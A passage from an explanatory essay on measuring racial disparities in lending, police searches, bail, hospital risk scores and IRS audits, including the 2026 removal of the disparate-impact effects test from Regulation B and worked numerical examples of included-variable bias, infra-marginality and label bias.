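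Bhutta and colleagues' estimate is better evidence about loan officers' discretion than García and Garriga's, which seems to leave much more room for human bias. García and Garriga found that among applicants whom the software had approved, lenders refused 14.0% of Black applicants and 5.3% of white applicants, and a gap of 6.6 percentage points remained after adjusting for finances and lender. But approved applicants have a wide range of credit scores, and lenders can set stricter requirements than the software's or refuse someone whose income they can't verify. Without the scores, the remaining gap doesn't isolate the effect of loan officers' discretion.

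The study's average gap of 1 or 2 points is compatible with serious discrimination by a few lenders. The study also covers only completed applications, so it misses people who give up earlier. Meehan and Park (2025), in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, found that Black borrowers were 41% more likely than white borrowers to have incomplete applications. Most importantly, adjusting for the score and the software's recommendation assumes that both are legitimate grounds for a lending decision, but a program that ignores race can still rely on something that excludes one group for no good reason.

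### A lender that refuses prepaid phones

Suppose a lender refuses every applicant with a prepaid phone plan and, among the rest, refuses exactly those who would default. Phone plans don't predict repayment, since 90% of applicants would repay whatever their group or plan. But 10% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2 have prepaid plans.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
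| Refused for having a prepaid phone | 100 | 400 |
| Refused because they would default | 90 | 60 |
| Total refused | 190 (19%) | 460 (46%) |
| Refused although they would repay | 90 | 360 |

The raw gap in refusal rates is 27 points. The lender refuses 100% of prepaid customers and 10% of everyone else in both groups, so a regression that adjusts for phone plans shows no disparity. Yet the lender has refused 360 people in Group 2 who would have repaid, four times as many as in Group 1. Among all those who would repay, it refuses 10% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2. The relevant gap is therefore 30 points, which is larger than the raw gap.

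This is included-variable bias, because the phone plan explains the refusals without justifying them. The law professor Ian Ayres drew attention to the problem in a 2005 article on organ transplants. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) contrast it with omitted-variable bias, in which an analyst leaves out relevant factors and may see discrimination where there is none. An analyst who instead controls for every variable in the lender's files may miss real discrimination. Jung and colleagues propose adjusting only for each person's estimated risk.

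Whether the regression should adjust for the phone plan depends on the legal claim. Someone alleging disparate treatment wants to know whether the lender applied its rule differently to each group. It didn't, and adjusting for the plan correctly shows this. But someone alleging disparate impact is challenging the rule itself, and adjusting for the plan assumes that the lender is justified in using it.

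The Boston study prompted a dispute of this kind. The economist Mark Zandi complained that Munnell and colleagues had left out whether the lender thought an applicant's credit history met its guidelines. Adding that judgment reduces the estimated effect of race. But lenders supplied it after deciding on the loan, and a loan officer who was harsher on Black applicants could have judged their credit histories more harshly too. In that case, the covariate would absorb the bias that the study was meant to measure.

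A factor that does predict repayment can mislead in the same way if the lender gives it too much weight. Suppose 11% of customers with prepaid phone plans default, compared with 10% of others. That might justify a slightly higher interest rate, but hardly a blanket refusal. Adjusting for the phone plan would still remove the whole gap, because the regression coefficient reflects the weight the lender gave the plan, even if that weight was excessive.

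### Whether a credit score should count

A credit score is much easier to justify as a covariate than a phone plan, because it predicts default. The Federal Reserve Board examined this in a 2007 report to Congress, using about 300,000 credit records matched with Social Security data on race. Scores separated safer borrowers from riskier ones within every racial group. The average Black score was at about the 26th percentile and the average white score at about the 54th.

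The scores were imperfectly calibrated and, on average, understated the risk of Black borrowers, who fell seriously behind more often than white borrowers with the same score. More expensive loans or later job losses may be part of the reason. The data are about two decades old, but they are evidence against the simple claim that scores make Black borrowers look riskier than they are.

Credit scores can still be less informative about one group than another. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), found that scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants. They traced most of the problem to thin credit files, which contain few past loans, rather than to the formula that turns a file into a score.

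An invented example shows why this matters even when scores are calibrated. Two groups each have 100 people, 10 of whom would default, and a lender accepts anyone whose estimated risk is below 8%. In Group 1, the scores imply a 5% risk for 80 people and a 30% risk for the other 20, so the lender accepts 80. In Group 2, half of the people have thin credit files, so the best available estimate for each of them is the average, 10%. The other half divide as in Group 1, with 40 at 5% and 10 at 30%, so the lender accepts only 40. The groups are equally risky and every score is accurate on average, but the approval rates are 80% and 40%. Another 40 people in Group 2 would have qualified if their files had been fuller. Adjusting for the score would make this gap disappear too.

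Whether credit scores should count is a separate question that better statistics can't answer. A credit record partly reflects how much money a person's family has. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, the median white family had $285,000 in wealth and the median Black family had $44,900. If two people who are equally careful with money lose their jobs, the one whose parents can cover a few bills can keep a clean record. People whom banks turned away in the past also had fewer chances to build a good record. Many landlords don't report rent payments, so years of paying on time may add nothing to a score.

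None of this makes the score a worse predictor. A family without savings is more likely to miss payments after losing a job, and a lender that ignored this could harm some borrowers, because a borrower who defaults can lose the home. But in lending, unlike in diabetes screening, the disadvantage that raises a group's risk also reduces the credit it receives. Someone may accept that scores predict default and still think it unfair for past exclusion from credit to limit who can borrow now.

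Distinguishing a score based on too little information from an accurate score that reflects an unjust history helps in choosing a remedy. If the borrower's credit file is thin, the lender needs more information. Fannie Mae's underwriting software has been able to count on-time rent since 2021, and the National Fair Housing Alliance favors using both rental payments and bank account cash flow. If the score is accurate but the history behind it is unjust, more data will only confirm the risk. Help with a down payment would reduce that risk, and a lending program for people whom ordinary standards exclude would spread its cost without understating it.

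A disparate impact claim can force a lender to consider other covariates. For example, a claimant could argue that adding rent records would work equally well and produce a smaller gap between groups.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

Federal rules allowed this kind of challenge for almost fifty years. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. Beginning in 1977, the regulation recognized an "effects test," its name for disparate impact. Under an official comment, borrowers could use the test to challenge neutral factors in a credit-scoring system.

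The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now administers the regulation, removed the test in April 2026. The new text states that ECOA does not recognize it. The change took effect on July 21, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) gives the wording of the statute as its main reason. In the 2015 Texas housing case, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions, not just the state of mind behind them, and this reading fits the law's purpose. ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate" on the basis of race, sex and other traits. The CFPB finds nothing in that language about consequences.

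The original rule relied on Congress's committee reports instead. A 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and it named *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides. The CFPB acknowledges this evidence but gives the text more weight. It adds that fear of liability might lead lenders to take race into account when designing policies, or deter them from trying cheaper or newer methods. It also says its reading avoids doubts about whether disparate impact liability is constitutional.

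The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Many objectors argued that the statute's wording resembles that of other laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims. They also cited the committee reports and decades of consistent interpretation, and said that the effects test was becoming more important as lenders adopted artificial intelligence. The CFPB replied to the practical objections that "policy cannot override the law," but this holds only if it has read the statute correctly. The Supreme Court has never ruled on that question, and the Senate report is unusually explicit, so the answer depends largely on how far judges will look beyond the statute's words.

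One industry group told the CFPB that lenders already have every incentive to lend to creditworthy people and to drop rules that get in the way. The prepaid phone example partly supports this argument, since the lender loses 450 good customers and would profit from dropping the rule. But the lender never learns how the people it refused would have repaid, because its records cover only the customers it accepted, who did well. A disparate impact claim would give it a reason to check. ECOA still forbids a lender from deliberately using phone plans as a stand-in for race, but a lender that had never thought about race would be safe under the new regulation.

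Mortgage lenders have gained less protection than this suggests, because the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans and the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling still allows disparate impact claims under that Act. The new rule matters more for car loans, credit cards and small business loans, where usually no second statute allows such claims.

The CFPB also narrowed two other parts of Regulation B. The ban on discouraging people from applying now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate. The rule also places new restrictions on special purpose credit programs, which let companies lend to groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. When a score is accurate but reflects past injustice, the rule therefore limits both the legal means of challenging the score and one of the remedies.

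Two groups of plaintiffs have sued. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two fair-lending consultancies filed the first case in Washington, D.C., on May 27. They argue that the rule is arbitrary, violates ECOA and exceeds the agency's authority, and that the agency skipped required procedures, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). The court may not consider these arguments, because the plaintiffs must first show that the rule directly interfered with their core activities, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes. The Alliance says that lenders will stop working with it to reduce disparate impact.

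The National Urban League (a civil rights organization) and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second case in Massachusetts on October 29. They are challenging all three changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent them. No ruling in either case had been reported by early December.

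## Police searches in California and adjustment for risk

An officer who searches a car learns within minutes whether it contained drugs or an illegal gun, while a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake. Researchers can use search results to estimate how likely each stopped person was to be carrying contraband, and then compare how often police search people from different groups at the same level of risk. At most of the large California agencies studied, these search rates differ.

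California's Racial and Identity Profiling Act of 2015 (RIPA) requires officers to record details of each stop, including the person's apparent race, the reason for the stop and what any search found. In *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used these records to study about 1.5 million stops made by 50 large agencies in 2022. They counted only discretionary searches, in which the officer had a choice, and so excluded searches such as those made under a warrant or after an arrest.

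| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 252,956 | 686,367 | 434,814 |
| Discretionary search rate | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Share of those searches that found contraband | 32% | 29% | 34% |

The raw disparity between Black and white people is 11 percentage points. In every 1,000 stops, officers searched about 136 Black people without finding anything, compared with 59 white people. (Yet the four-fifths rule wouldn't flag the gap. The good outcome here is to avoid a search, which 80% of Black people and 91% of white people did, a ratio of 0.88.)

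Differences in behavior might explain some of the gap in search rates. Suspicion of a crime was the reason for 31% of stops of Black people and 26% of stops of white people, and it gives officers more reason to search than a speeding violation does. But the figure for Hispanic people was only 24%, and officers still searched them more often than they searched white people.

### Hit rates and infra-marginality

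Gary Becker's outcome test, which he also proposed for lending, is a simple check that compares hit rates, the share of searches that find contraband. The reasoning is that if officers require less evidence to search Black people, a larger share of those searches should find nothing.

As with loan defaults, infra-marginality can make this test misleading, because an average hit rate includes people far above the officers' cutoff as well as borderline cases.

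Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example. Some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the rest 75%. For Black drivers, the chances are 1% and 50%. Officers search everyone with at least a 10% chance, whatever their race. Their hit rate is 75% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers, so the outcome test wrongly indicates discrimination against Black drivers.

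The test can also miss discrimination, as it probably did in Raleigh, North Carolina. Officers there searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers, with hit rates of 16% and 13%. Hit rates alone suggested that officers searched white drivers on weaker evidence. But searches prompted by the sight of suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers as in stops of white drivers, and about half of such searches succeed. They can raise a group's hit rate even if officers also search many of its members on weak evidence.

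To deal with this, Simoiu and colleagues developed a "threshold test", a statistical model that uses search and hit rates from many departments to estimate together each group's distribution of risk and the level of risk above which police search its members. In Raleigh, the estimated cutoff was 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. Across North Carolina's 100 largest local departments, it was 7% for Black drivers and 15% for white drivers, although their hit rates were only three points apart, at 29% and 32%. However, these results depend on the assumed shape of the risk distribution.

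Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, propose a method that needs weaker assumptions. They look for groups that officers search more often *and* with less success. The proof is in their 2024 preprint. Suppose officers do not apply a lower cutoff to Black people than to white people. If the Black people they stop are generally riskier than the white people, searches of them will succeed at least as often. If they are generally less risky, officers will search them no more often. Neither case produces both a higher search rate and a lower success rate, so if both appear, the cutoff for Black people must be lower.

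Gaebler and Goel applied this test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. It indicated a lower standard for searching Black people at 33 agencies and for searching Hispanic people at 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have implied that about a third of the agencies applied a lower standard for searching white people than for searching Black people. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) also considered both search rates and hit rates, using more than 60 million state patrol stops in 20 states, and likewise found a lower standard for searching Black and Hispanic drivers.

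The combined test assumes that one group's share of the people at each level of risk never falls as the risk rises. This can fail if officers find it easier to tell who is carrying contraband in one group than in the other. Simoiu and colleagues describe officers who search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. Those figures fit cutoffs of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which are harder on red drivers, but they also fit cutoffs of 30% and 25%, which are harder on blue drivers. Such situations need not be unusual, because innocent people who expect the police to mistreat them may act as nervously as guilty people, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

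Gaebler and Goel could not check the assumption directly in the California records, although it held approximately in data on pedestrian stops. Their test also cannot show intent, because officers who sincerely overestimate the risk that Black people pose would produce the same pattern as officers who dislike Black people.

### Comparing people at equal risk

Grossman and colleagues used more of the detail in the records, through a method called risk-adjusted regression. It has three steps:

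1. Take the people whom an agency's officers chose to search, and train a model to predict which searches found contraband.
2. Use the model to estimate the risk for everyone the agency stopped, including those whom officers didn't search.
3. Compare the search rates of people in different groups who have the same estimated risk.

For the first step, they used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of simple questions about the stop. The model used the traffic violation or suspected crime, the officer's stated reasons for searching, and other recorded facts. It also used race and gender, in case these were correlated with relevant facts that the officer could see but didn't record. Leaving out race and gender gave similar results.

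The third step fits an equation of the form

P(D = 1 | A = a, S = s) = αₐ + γs

where D = 1 means that the officer searched the person, s is the estimated risk and γ is how strongly searches depend on it. If risk explains the whole gap between two groups, they have the same α. A difference in α means that officers search one group more often than its risk accounts for.

In an invented example, officers stop 1,000 people from each of two groups. Each person has either a 10% or a 50% chance of carrying contraband.

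| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People at 10% risk | 800 | 700 |
| Searched | 40 (5%) | 70 (10%) |
| People at 50% risk | 200 | 300 |
| Searched | 100 (50%) | 180 (60%) |
| Total searched | 140 (14%) | 250 (25%) |
| Searches that find contraband | 54 (39%) | 97 (39%) |

The raw disparity is 11 percentage points. If officers had searched Group 2 at Group 1's rate for each level of risk, they would have searched 185 of its members, or 18.5%. The greater risk in Group 2 therefore explains 4.5 points of the gap, and 6.5 points remain. The outcome test would not have revealed this remaining gap because the two groups' hit rates are almost identical. Officers search more low-risk people in Group 2, which lowers its hit rate, but the group also has more high-risk people, which raises it.

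Adjusting for risk differs from adjusting for everything in an officer's report. An officer might search people for "furtive movements" that have nothing to do with contraband. Controlling for those movements would hide the disparity these searches cause, just as controlling for phone plans did in the lending example. In a risk adjustment, the movements matter only to the extent that they help predict whether a search will find contraband.

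Grossman and colleagues report detailed results for the ten largest agencies in their data, which include the Los Angeles and San Diego police departments. At most of these agencies, officers were significantly more likely to search both Black and Hispanic people than white people with a similar estimated risk. The raw disparity therefore remained after adjusting for risk, which is a much fairer test than comparing search rates.

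A single coefficient can hide differences within a group, however. Jung and colleagues, who developed the method, found in *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) that police frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people of similar risk when that risk was low, but less often when it was high. Whether such a pattern counts as a disparity against one group depends on how much weight each level of risk receives.

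### Fewer searches and more finds

A gap in search rates that risk doesn't explain suggests that officers could search more efficiently. Grossman and colleagues tested this by ranking everyone an agency stopped by estimated risk and supposing that officers searched only those above a single cutoff. They looked for cutoffs at which officers would find at least as much contraband as before without doing more searches. They predicted the number of finds by adding up the estimated risks of everyone above the cutoff.

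In the invented example, officers make 390 searches and find contraband 151 times. Suppose they instead search no one at 10% risk and a random 70% of the people at 50% risk, regardless of group. They would then make 350 searches and find contraband 175 times. The search rate would stay at 14% for Group 1 but fall from 25% to 21% for Group 2. The remaining seven-point gap would be due entirely to the difference in risk.

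Because an officer can't run a random forest at the roadside, the researchers also built simple rules. These leave out race and gender and use only the city, the violation or suspected offense, whether contraband was in plain view and whether there was other evidence of a crime. The officer would add two small whole numbers and compare the total with a cutoff for that city and offense.

The study predicted that at most of the ten agencies, some version of these rules would find at least as much contraband with fewer searches and smaller disparities for both Black and Hispanic people. An earlier version of the study reached a similar conclusion about 2.2 million pedestrian stops in New York City between 2008 and 2011. No department tested these predictions by trying the rules. Grossman and colleagues concede that even simple arithmetic may be unrealistic when an officer has only seconds to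 decide.

The exercise corresponds to the last step of the legal test, in which the claimant proposes an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity. But it is doubtful that disparate impact law applies to police searches. The researchers present their results as a guide to better policy and say the results don't prove that any agency broke the law.

They also point out that the legal test can overlook policies that would help everyone. Suppose police search 1% of Black residents and 1% of white residents because of furtive movements, which turn out to predict nothing. Dropping this practice would cut the rates to 0.5% for Black residents and 0.4% for white residents. Both groups would be better off, but the change would create a disparity, so disparate impact law would not require the police to make it.

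### The dispute over error rates

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses a different measure to study New York City judges, who decide whether defendants should wait for trial in jail. The judges are supposed to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, such as failing to appear in court. The paper defines disparate impact as the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants who have the same potential for misconduct, based on what they would actually do if released.

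Grossman and colleagues object that infra-marginality distorts this measure too. In their example, a judge faces 100 defendants from each of two groups. Low-risk defendants have a 10% chance of violating the terms of their release, and high-risk defendants have a 40% chance. The judge can tell who is high-risk, detains them all and releases everyone else. The only difference between the groups is that 30% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2 are high-risk.

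| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk defendants, all released | 70 | 60 |
| High-risk defendants, all detained | 30 | 40 |
| Defendants who would comply if released | 81 | 78 |
| Compliant defendants whom the judge releases | 63 (78%) | 54 (69%) |
| Defendants who would violate if released | 19 | 22 |
| Violators whom the judge releases | 7 (37%) | 6 (27%) |

The judge applied the same rule to everyone, but the true negative rate, the share of compliant defendants whom the judge releases, is 78% in Group 1 and 69% in Group 2. Most high-risk defendants would comply if released, but the judge can't tell which ones. Group 2 has more high-risk defendants, so a larger share of its compliant defendants are high-risk and go to jail.

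Arnold and colleagues' measure averages the gap among compliant defendants and the gap among violators, weighting each by how common those defendants are overall:

(78% − 69%) × 0.79 + (37% − 27%) × 0.21 ≈ 9 points.

The raw gap in release rates is 10 points, so nearly all of it counts as disparate impact under this measure. The judge could reduce the measured disparity only by detaining some low-risk defendants or releasing some high-risk ones.

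Arnold and colleagues compare defendants by their potential for misconduct, not by the evidence in front of the judge, because they argue that the evidence can itself reflect discrimination. If police arrest Black people more readily, a judge who relies on arrest records may jail Black defendants more often than white defendants who are just as likely to misbehave. Comparing only defendants with similar records would hide this disparity.

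Arnold and colleagues' method also has an advantage when outcomes are missing. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have appeared in court. But New York assigns cases to judges almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. If one judge released everyone, that judge's cases would show the true rate of misconduct in each group. No judge does, so they extrapolate from the most lenient judges and use the estimated rates to adjust the gap in releases. The city's judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants, and about 4.2 points of that gap remained after the adjustment.

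The bail example shows that a judge with a single standard could produce a gap similar to those 4.2 points, so the gap alone doesn't prove that judges used a double standard. Arnold and colleagues find signs of racial bias, but through a separate model that makes further assumptions about how judges decide. They also acknowledge that a gap on their measure is "perhaps not sufficient" to win a disparate impact case, because a claimant may need to show that a less discriminatory rule would work about as well. The legal disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears.

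The measure still matters to defendants, because a person who would have complied has a 31% chance of going to jail in Group 2, compared with 22% in Group 1. If the judge had perfect information, both figures would be zero. A large gap is therefore a good reason to look for better evidence about defendants, though not a good reason to tell the judge to decide differently on the same evidence. Similarly, a gap among equally capable job applicants is a reason to look for a better test.

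The law professor Deborah Hellman similarly treats unequal error rates as a reason to investigate. Grossman and colleagues prefer to begin with selection rates, because judges and lawyers can easily see that different risks might explain a gap in selection rates. They worry that a gap in error rates sounds like proof of unfairness to anyone who doesn't know about infra-marginality.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* extends Arnold and colleagues' approach to software that recommends bail decisions, and Hull and other economists applied it to child protection in 2023. In the California search data, the choice of measure usually made little difference, probably because the groups had similar distributions of risk at most agencies. In Fairfield, however, risk-adjusted regression suggested an unjustified disparity in searches of Hispanic people, while Arnold and colleagues' measure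 did not. The distributions of risk there differed markedly between groups, which is when infra-marginality causes the most trouble.

### What the records leave out

Police can't learn what they would have found on people they didn't search, so Grossman and colleagues' model assumes that these people were as likely to be carrying contraband as searched people with similar records. This assumption is wrong if officers respond to something they don't record, such as a bulge in a jacket. If officers noticed such signs more often in Black people, those signs could explain part of the remaining gap. At several agencies, the estimated disparity persisted even when the researchers allowed for an unrecorded factor about as informative as the offense that led to the stop.

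A more awkward problem is that officers usually record signs of crime only when they search someone. If an officer sees something suspicious but lets the person go, the record may not mention it. Grossman and colleagues assumed that people who weren't searched had shown no such signs, except where officers found contraband in plain view. The estimated risk therefore partly depends on the decision it is supposed to explain, as did the lenders' after-the-fact judgments of credit history in the Boston mortgage study.

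Officers may also slant their records, for example by giving a stronger reason for a search they made on a hunch. If this happens more often with Black drivers, the model could overestimate their risk and make the disparity look smaller than it is. Officers cited the smell of contraband in 8% of their searches of Black people and 1% of those of white people, but the records don't show how much of that difference was real.

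The people police stop may be a biased sample. Suppose officers stop 100 white people and 100 Black people for equally good reasons, and search 30 of each. They also stop 200 Black people for no good reason and search 20 of them. Officers will then have searched 30% of the white people they stopped but only 17% of the Black people. Comparing people at equal risk doesn't solve the problem, because no white people in the data resemble the 200. Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo made the general argument in 2020 that police records can mask discrimination if the stops were biased.

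Grossman and colleagues had no data on people whom police didn't stop. When looking for better policies, they partly allowed for this by comparing searches with each group's share of the local population. Gaebler and Goel suggest that traffic stops, which make up most of the California data, may be less prone to bias than stops of pedestrians.

Finally, the analysis assumes that officers search only to find contraband and that every find is equally valuable. Officers gave safety as a reason for 36% of searches of Black people and 27% of searches of white people. By the logic of the threshold rule, a search that might uncover a gun is worthwhile at a lower risk than one that might uncover a little cannabis. This could justify some of the disparity if Black people whom police stopped were more likely to be armed than white people with the same overall risk of carrying contraband. But officers'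 fears for their safety may also reflect a stereotype.

### The latest official figures

California's official reports have shown a similar pattern for several years. The report on stops in 2022 found that officers were more likely to search people they perceived as Black or Latino, but less likely to find anything illegal when they did, according to KPBS's *California report confirms widespread racial disparities in policing* (2024). Andrea Guerrero, who co-chairs the state board that produces the reports, said it was time to stop asking whether racial profiling exists because "we've answered that question with voluminous data."

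Statewide averages alone don't quite support that conclusion, because they combine agencies that search at very different rates. In North Carolina, the state patrol made 47% of all stops but only 12% of searches. If white drivers mostly encounter an agency that rarely searches anyone, a statewide gap can appear even if every agency treats the groups alike, as happened with Berkeley's departments. The agency-level studies are better evidence because they avoid this problem. The Public Policy Institute of California's *Have Racial Disparities in Law Enforcement Stops Narrowed* also found that Black and Latino people were still more likely to be searched after accounting for key features of the stop.

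The newest figures, from the Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board's *2027 Annual RIPA Report Stop Data Section Draft* (2026), cover nearly 5.5 million stops in 2025. The board is still reviewing the draft. Police stopped Black people about 2.3 times as often as expected from their share of the population. They searched 10.7% of the Black people they stopped and, judging by the draft's other figures, about 7.3% of the white people. These rates include searches that officers had to make, so they are not comparable with the 20% and 9% in Grossman and colleagues' study.

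The hit rate was again higher for White people, at 29.5%, than for Black people. Searches based only on consent found something less often, 18% of the time overall and 15% for Black people. In a frisk, an officer pats down someone's clothing for weapons. Officers frisked Black people most often, in 3.6% of stops, but those frisks also had the highest success rate, at 13.4%. Gaebler and Goel's test would therefore be inconclusive for frisks, even though the same draft shows both warning signs for searches.

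## Hospital and tax scores that measured the wrong thing

Hospitals and tax agencies often have to rely on less direct records than the result of a police search. Nobody writes down how much a patient needs extra care, for example, so a hospital may use the patient's medical bills instead. When the recorded outcome stands in badly for the one that matters, the result is label bias. ("Label" is the machine learning term for the outcome that a model learns to predict.)

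Label bias can make a faulty explanation of a disparity look sound. An analyst may find that people with equal risk scores received equal treatment, but the scores estimate the wrong thing. This happened with software that chose hospital patients for extra help, and a related problem affected tax audits in the United States.

### A hospital score that predicted bills

Care management programs give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to help decide who gets in. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million Americans a year.

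For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained patients' medical records and their scores from one widely used program. The program did not use race. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for extra care and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

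| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Annual cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Annual cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Black patients at the cutoff for automatic selection had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anemia and kidney function. Yet the two groups' costs were close, because the software was trained to predict a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost.

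There was some reason to use cost, since sicker people usually need more care and the program was partly meant to save money. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Between patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was still $1,144.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Even insured people can have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, especially if they are poor. Black patients also tend to trust the health system less, and studies have found that doctors misjudge their pain tolerance. Spending patterns fit this account, since Black patients have lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

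Adjusting for predicted cost would have made the selection look fair. The hospital identified every patient whose predicted cost was above the 97th percentile, regardless of race, so conditional statistical parity held exactly. A risk-adjusted regression that measured risk by cost would also have found no disparity.

The raw selection rates were even more misleading. Black patients made up 12% of the records but almost 18% of those above the automatic cutoff. The score therefore selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients, a gap that would have been flagged under the four-fifths rule as a disadvantage for white patients.

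To estimate how many Black patients the score had passed over, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could expect a change that large in practice, because the simulation used illnesses from the same year that the software was trying to predict and never brought in a sick white patient from below the cutoff.

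A second experiment is a better guide. The researchers trained new models on the same data and changed only the label:

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

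Replacing cost with health nearly doubled the Black share. The patients whom the health model selected accounted for less spending but more illness.

Even a count of chronic conditions is an imperfect label, because it includes only conditions a doctor has diagnosed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor access to care leads to underdiagnosis, so the count may still understate how sick Black patients are. The hospital also assumes that the sickest patients gain the most from the program, which may not be true of someone whose condition no nurse can improve.

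### Hospital scores since 2019

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the company and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They then began working on a version for general use.

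Later work has made this kind of error easier to detect. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested whether a tool called AEquity could pick the least biased label from total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. The tool needed the records of only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to do so. A hospital could run such a test before paying for a full model.

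*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) audited the commercial score again and compared two new models that differed only in what they were trained to predict. The model trained to predict cost underestimated Black patients' illness, relative to white patients', by 0.47 conditions more than the model trained to predict health did. That is a large difference, since the average patient had 1.35 conditions.

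The same audit found a gap between men and women that a comparison by race would miss. The model trained on cost overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, while the model trained on health showed no such gap. The commercial score, converted into a prediction of illness, had a smaller gap of 0.11. A single bad label can therefore harm one group and favor another. If the two errors add together, Black men are harmed most, and the average for all Black patients understates the harm to Black men.

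These results make a strong case for changing the label, but they don't reveal how many hospitals have done so.

### Who the IRS audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about one tax return in 200. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for tax year 2014. The researchers wanted to compare audit rates by race, but the IRS doesn't record it.

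They estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighborhood, using Bayes' rule. Suppose 12% of taxpayers are Black, so the odds that a given taxpayer is Black are 12 to 88. If the taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common and the neighborhood four times as common, the odds become

12/88 × 3 × 2 × 4 ≈ 3.3

or a probability of about 77%. This calculation assumes that the three clues are independent among people of the same race, which isn't quite true. The researchers therefore checked the estimates against 2.5 million taxpayers whose race they could find in North Carolina voter records.

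They then calculated the gap in two ways. The lower estimate counts the taxpayer in the example as 77% of a Black taxpayer and 23% of a non-Black one, which makes the groups look more alike than they are. The higher estimate fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability that a taxpayer is Black, then compares the line's values at 0% and 100%. It can exaggerate the gap if the names and neighborhoods that suggest someone is Black are also associated with poverty, which can itself attract audits. The North Carolina data indicated that the true gap lay between the two estimates.

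The IRS audited Black taxpayers an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as other taxpayers. The lower estimate corresponds to audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others.

Black taxpayers are more likely than others to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), but in Elzayn and colleagues' main breakdown, this explains only about a fifth of the overall gap in audit rates. The exact share depends on the method. The credit supplements the wages of low- and middle-income workers and pays more to those with children, and the IRS audits people who claim it more than four times as often as people who don't. Among EITC claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims and faced 43% of the audits, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*.

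The IRS was more likely to audit Black EITC claimants than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, and the same was true among claimants who had underreported nothing. Ordinary audits can't show whether Black claimants underreport more, because the IRS chooses whom to audit on suspicion. The researchers instead used nearly 72,000 audits from a random sample of taxpayers, whose returns the IRS checks almost line by line.

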